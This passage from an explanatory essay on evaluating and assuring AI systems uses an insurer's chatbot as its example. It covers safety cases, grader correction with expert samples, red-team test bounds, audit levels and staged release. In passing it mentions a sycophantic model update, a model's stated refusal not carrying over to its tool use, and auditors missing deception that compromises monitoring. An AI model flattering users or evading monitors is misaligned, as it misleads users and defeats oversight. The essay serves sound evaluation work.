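A large decision depends on many such records. An assurance case combines them in a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the known doubts about it. The insurer's main claim might be that the chatbot can answer customers without staff checking every reply. To support it, the insurer would give evidence that the answers are usually correct and that the chatbot does not reveal other customers' details. It would also list ways the argument could fail, such as a grader that misreads policies in the same way as the chatbot, and explain what it has done about them.

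Railways, the nuclear industry and the armed forces have for years used assurance cases about safety, called safety cases. One completed in 2005 for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, failed badly. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked or overflowed onto a hot pipe in a Nimrod over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The government commissioned an independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the one that probably caused the fire, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's project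 team did not read the reports carefully and later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

The officials had treated a signed safety case as proof that the aircraft was safe. The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have found the hazard and prevented the loss, so it recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls them "invaluable" but warns of "paper safety". Few people at the base that flew the Nimrods had known that the aircraft had a safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write short documents themselves, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and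 to call them "risk cases". The name matters because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm, credits the inquiry with the creation of an independent regulator for military aviation.

AI makes paper safety easier to produce because a language model can write a fluent safety case that nobody at the company understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether the person who approves a release can explain the argument, predict what would happen if part of it failed, respond to challenges and list what they do not understand. The researchers wrote such tests for an imaginary robot manufacturer but have not yet given them to a real decision-maker. Even so, an insurer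 could ask its signatory to name the most serious unresolved risk from memory, which QinetiQ's staff probably could not have done.

### Check the proxy against a random sample

The insurer's record gives a reason to trust the grader, but the insurer still has to find out how often the grader is wrong. It can ask experts, in this case experienced claims handlers, to judge a random sample of the answers, and use their verdicts as reference outcomes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few expensive judgements with many cheap ones. For an average, the formula is

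estimate = mean of the proxy over all cases + mean of (outcome − proxy) in the sample.

Suppose the grader passes 92 per cent of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 400, it passes 368 and fails 32. Experts reject 76 of the answers it passed and accept 8 of those it failed. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the outcome (the experts' verdict) minus the proxy (the grader's) is −1 for 76 answers, +1 for 8 and 0 for the rest. The mean difference is −68/400, or −17 percentage points, so the experts would accept an estimated 92 − 17 = 75 per cent of all the answers.

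The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*v*/*n* + *w*/*N*),

where *v* is the variance of the differences in the sample of *n* answers, and *w* is the variance of the grader's verdicts on all *N*. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.181/400 + 0.074/10,000), or 4.2 points. The table compares this lenient grader with a more careful one that also passes 92 per cent.

| | Lenient grader | Careful grader |
|---|---|---|
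| Passed by the grader but rejected by experts | 76 | 14 |
| Failed by the grader but accepted by experts | 8 | 2 |
| Combined estimate | 75%, ± 4.2 points | 89%, ± 2.0 points |
| Estimate from the 400 expert verdicts alone | 75%, ± 4.2 points | 89%, ± 3.1 points |

The lenient grader's 10,000 verdicts add about as much precision as seven or eight more expert judgements would, while the careful grader's add as much as more than 500 would. Both sets of verdicts gave a figure of 92 per cent, so the insurer could not have told the graders apart without the sample. If it had treated the lenient grader's verdicts as expert judgements, it would have reported 92 per cent with a margin of error of half a point, and been wrong by 17 points.

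The formula works even with a poor grader, but the sample the experts check must be representative. If staff choose the 400 answers from customers who complained, the correction will be too large. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used to check them. If the insurer keeps rewording the grader's instructions until it agrees with the experts on those 400 answers, the correction will look small, although the grader may still be too lenient on the other 9,600. A very inaccurate grader can also make the margin wider than it would be with the experts' sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the grader less weight when its verdicts are uninformative.

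The insurer can't answer every question with the same sample. If only 20 of the 400 answers concern flood damage, it will learn little about those and may need to sample more of them. Comparing two chatbots is also difficult. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that agrees with the truth 95 per cent of the time can still overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five. Without further checks, it can only be trusted to rank models that are more than ten points apart.

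A weak grader can reverse the ranking of the models it grades. In one demonstration, the researchers used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for a multiple-choice benchmark, and 84 per cent of them were right. They then created hypothetical versions of Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its mistakes. When a correction replaced a wrong answer that GPT-4 shared, the improved version lost a mark. The rankings became badly distorted despite the grader's seemingly respectable accuracy.

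### What a clean test result rules out

Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample of 400. Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 privacy tests and the chatbot never reveals another customer's details. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

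*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to public sets of harmful requests. A clean result on 520 requests puts the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 174, and a clean result on 2,100 puts it at one in 701. The paper also calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 73 per cent chance of passing all 313 requests in StrongREJECT. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent would take nearly 3,000 requests, more than any of the eight sets it examined contains. For a model that fails once in 100 requests, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large.

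The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. If the insurer's 1,000 runs consist of 50 questions asked 20 times each, and the chatbot always gives the same response to a repeated question, the insurer has in effect run only 50 tests, and the upper bound is about 6 per cent. Tests that are unlike real use can make the failure rate look too high or too low. Hostile questions may produce more failures than ordinary customers' questions would, but a determined thief may think of a question that the testers missed and repeat it until the insurer notices.

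### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A benchmark score has a similar limit. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

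Suppose a chatbot takes a test of 200 insurance questions many times, and always gets the same 160 right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 per cent. If the 200 questions are a random sample of those the testers could have written, its generalised accuracy is 80 per cent with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Suppose a rival always gets 168 right, including 20 that the first chatbot gets wrong, but gets 12 wrong that the first gets right. The rival is certainly four points better on this test. On similar questions, its lead is four points with a margin of error of 5.5, so it may not be better. Adding questions can reduce that uncertainty, but repeating the same test can't.

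Keller and colleagues used results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. This method can show differences that an average score hides. According to NIST's *New Report*, a set of AI models averaged about 83 per cent on two tasks, reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. The models tended to be consistently right or consistently wrong on a given table question, but were more likely to change their answers when asked the same logic question again. A user who asks twice and compares the answers would therefore catch more mistakes in logic than in table-reading.

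Generalised accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark. The insurer cannot learn from it whether customers ask such questions or understand the answers. After testing 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, researchers at Princeton told NIST that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and recommended that evaluators also measure reliability.

### Give every alert an owner and a deadline

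Once the chatbot is in use, the insurer will rely on alerts to find the failures its tests missed. An alert is only the first of the five steps from detection to effect, so somebody has to take the other four. Suppose a program raises an alert when a reply contains another customer's policy number. The engineer on duty is responsible for responding within 15 minutes and can switch off the chatbot without asking a manager. If she does not respond in time, the software switches the chatbot off and sends customers to human staff.

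The automatic shutdown is a safe default that takes effect if nobody makes a decision. At 200 replies an hour, it limits the insurer to about 50 more replies after an alert. Without it, the system would send 6,000 more if the alert arrived early on Sunday and waited 30 hours for the office to open. However, switching a system off isn't always safe. A hospital that turns off a sepsis alarm needs nurses who are ready to check patients more often. And if false alarms trigger a shutdown too often, staff will be tempted to disable it.

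Some rules are also unsuitable for automatic enforcement. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, suggest asking four questions about each rule. Can the system observe the event before or as it happens? Is the rule clear enough for a program to apply? Is there time to intervene? Can someone prove afterwards what happened? A ban on payments above $500 without approval passes all four, so software can block a payment that breaks it. A rule that the chatbot should treat bereaved customers with care is too vague for a program to apply and needs a person's judgement. The framework is based on a review of 24 sources and a hypothetical example, so nobody has yet shown that it improves results, but it is a quick way to find rules that are written down but not enforced.

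The insurer can test its arrangements with drills. It could create a fictional customer, make the chatbot reveal that customer's policy number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and time how long the chatbot takes to stop replying. The drill should be unannounced, because a team that expects one will be watching. It should continue until the chatbot has actually stopped and a caller has reached a person. Koch and Wellbrock cite evidence that a model's refusal in text does not reliably carry over to what it does with its tools, so a message from the chatbot that it has stopped is not enough. A drill would probably have exposed the broken command for quitting one of Anthropic's hacking tests.

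### Let certificates lapse when the system changes

An unexpired certificate may no longer apply if the supplier replaces the underlying model or the insurer lets the chatbot make payments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change to any of them would automatically suspend or downgrade the certificate until an auditor has reviewed the change.

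Nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change to a certified system. A full audit after every small update would be unaffordable, but a rule that ignores small updates can miss their combined effect. Suppose a certified chatbot answers 89 per cent of questions correctly, and only a fall of more than three points triggers a review. Five updates that each lower its score by two points would bring it down to 79 per cent without triggering one. The auditor can prevent this by comparing each version with the one it certified rather than with the previous version.

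Different parts of a company also change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest thoroughly reviewing things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the system's behaviour. Customers would also need to be able to see that a certificate had lapsed. A badge on the supplier's website could show this if it linked to the auditor's current register instead of being only a picture.

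They also want auditors to state how thorough they have been, using four AI assurance levels:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks, with use of the model and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with test logs, decision records and interviews | Problems outside the samples, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
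| 3, high | Years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A buyer could tell from an audit's level what the auditor took on trust. At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements, so a clean result is poor protection against a company that lies.

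But buyers could easily mistake a higher level for better safeguards. It means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which might be that the company's safeguards are very poor. If suppliers advertise "level 3" without that conclusion, the level will become another proxy for safety. Several of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, although the table gives an unusually frank account of what audits miss.

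### Keep some measures out of training and pay

The insurer's grader will become less informative if the supplier trains the chatbot to score well on it, or if the insurer pays managers a bonus for a high pass rate. The surrogation experiments support using several measures, but all of them can become targets. The insurer should therefore keep at least one measure, such as the experts' verdicts on a random sample, out of both training and bonuses.

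The US government is doing something similar for benchmarks. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see, which guards against contamination. Brundage and colleagues want the same protection during audits, with test environments where the company can't observe or influence what the auditor does.

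Secrecy isn't enough if the insurer uses the measure to choose between versions. Suppose the supplier offers 20 versions of the chatbot, each exactly 89 per cent accurate, and experts judge a separate sample of 400 answers from each. The version with the best result will score about 92 per cent on average, through luck alone. The insurer can correct this by asking the experts to judge a fresh sample from the version it chose and reporting only that result.

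### Release in stages

Even a well-maintained measure can miss problems that arise only when customers use the system. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that first tests whether a model works as advertised, then has people try to misuse it, and finally observes people using it in realistic conditions. A company can go further by releasing the system to a growing share of its customers.

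Early in the release, the insurer might let the chatbot answer only the questions it is most confident about and send the rest to staff. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a method for choosing the rule that decides which answers to release. Experts judge answers from a pilot, and the method selects the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a set limit. It also caps the chance that the chosen rule exceeds that limit.

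For example, suppose the insurer will accept an error rate of up to 5 per cent. Experts reject 6 of 300 answers released under a strict rule and 12 of 300 released under a looser one. Both observed rates, 2 and 4 per cent, are below the limit. But allowing for chance and for the fact that the insurer is testing two rules, the true rate could be as high as 4.3 per cent under the strict rule and about 7 per cent under the looser one. The insurer should therefore start with the strict rule, even though the looser one would save more work.

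Stages also limit the harm from rare failures. Suppose the chatbot reveals another customer's details in one conversation in 10,000:

| Stage | Conversations | Chance of no leak | Leaks expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check each reply before sending it | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 per cent of customers | 10,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 10 per cent of customers | 100,000 | Less than 0.01% | 10 |

If the insurer had given the chatbot to everyone at once, a million conversations would have produced about 100 leaks. Releasing it in stages will almost certainly give the insurer a chance to find the fault before then. But a customer who sees a stranger's policy number may not report it, so the insurer needs to search the replies for such numbers and not just count complaints. Good customer ratings would not be enough either, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update.

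### Every check is itself a proxy

A sceptic could object that the claims handlers' verdicts are also a proxy for correct answers, and that checking them would require another proxy. This problem does occur in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compares a grader with "ground truth" for 54 sets of code, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on those experts had labelled the other 39, so for most of the code the reported agreement is between two models.

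Audits of benchmarks can also go wrong. *Auditing the Audit* examines five safety benchmarks with two models and identifies five kinds of fault in the auditing process. In one, auditors think they have altered the test questions to see whether a score holds up, but their software has left the questions unchanged without warning, so the score looks robust when it has not been tested. None of the ten benchmark-model combinations produced a result that met the paper's standard for confirmation.

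An imperfect check can still be useful, but it has to be closer to the property than the proxy is, or at least fail for different reasons. Suppose the grader misses 10 per cent of wrong answers and the experts miss 20 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2 per cent of wrong answers get past both. If the grader learned from the same experts and misses only answers that they also miss, the experts catch none of its mistakes and 10 per cent still get through. Spending money on a different kind of check can therefore be better than repeating the same one more carefully.

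The insurer can also stop checking once further checks would not change its decision. It needs 85 per cent of answers to be correct, and its estimate with the careful grader is 89 per cent, plus or minus two points. That margin allows for chance in the sample but not for the experts' own mistakes. Even at the low end, 87 per cent, the experts would have to overstate the chatbot's accuracy by more than two points to change the decision. The insurer can give some answers to a second expert to see whether an error that large is plausible, as METR tested its reviewers by including human-written code. If it isn't, the insurer can stop. If the requirement were 88 per cent, the same evidence would not be enough, because the low end of the estimate would fall below it.

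### Reference outcomes cost too much

AI graders reduce the cost of expert judgement less than many people hope. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it assesses, even the best correction can at most halve the number of expert judgements needed. This seriously limits developers of the most capable models, who have no better model to use as a grader. The insurer's careful grader can reduce the number further because it is right more often than the chatbot it assesses.

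*EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on business decisions, notes that a different panel of experts would produce different scores, and that the organisation loses access to its original experts over time. Adding newer models to the comparison eventually becomes impractical without repeating the whole study.

For common failures, though, the cost is often modest. A sample of 400 gives almost the same precision whether the chatbot answers 10,000 questions or ten million. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also work out how to divide a budget. If staff choose answers at random, the best share to send to experts is

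√((*g*/*h*) × *E*/(*V* − *E*)),

where *g* and *h* are the costs of a grader's verdict and an expert's, *E* is the average squared difference between their verdicts, and *V* is the variance of the experts' verdicts. Suppose an expert's verdict costs $10 and a grader's costs one cent. For the careful grader, *E* is 0.04 and *V* is about 0.098, so the insurer should send 2.6 per cent of answers to experts. Checking 10,000 answers this way costs about $2,700. Getting the same precision from experts alone would cost about $6,200.

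For the lenient grader, *E* is 0.21 and *V* is 0.19. Once *E* gets close to *V*, the grader no longer helps and the formula does not apply, so the insurer should spend its whole budget on experts. It needs a small pilot first to estimate these values. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert judgements to plan for, and warns that people who treat predictions as expert judgements will plan for too few. Sending difficult questions to experts more often can save more money, as long as staff record the probability of choosing each question and correct for it.

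The objection is much stronger for rare failures and for outcomes that take years to appear. To show that the chatbot leaks details less than once in a million conversations, the insurer would need about three million tests without a leak. It can avoid most of that testing by changing the system. If the chatbot can open only the records of the customer who has logged in, it can't reveal anybody else's, however badly it behaves. The insurer would still have to check that the restriction works, but it can do so directly by trying to open another customer's record.
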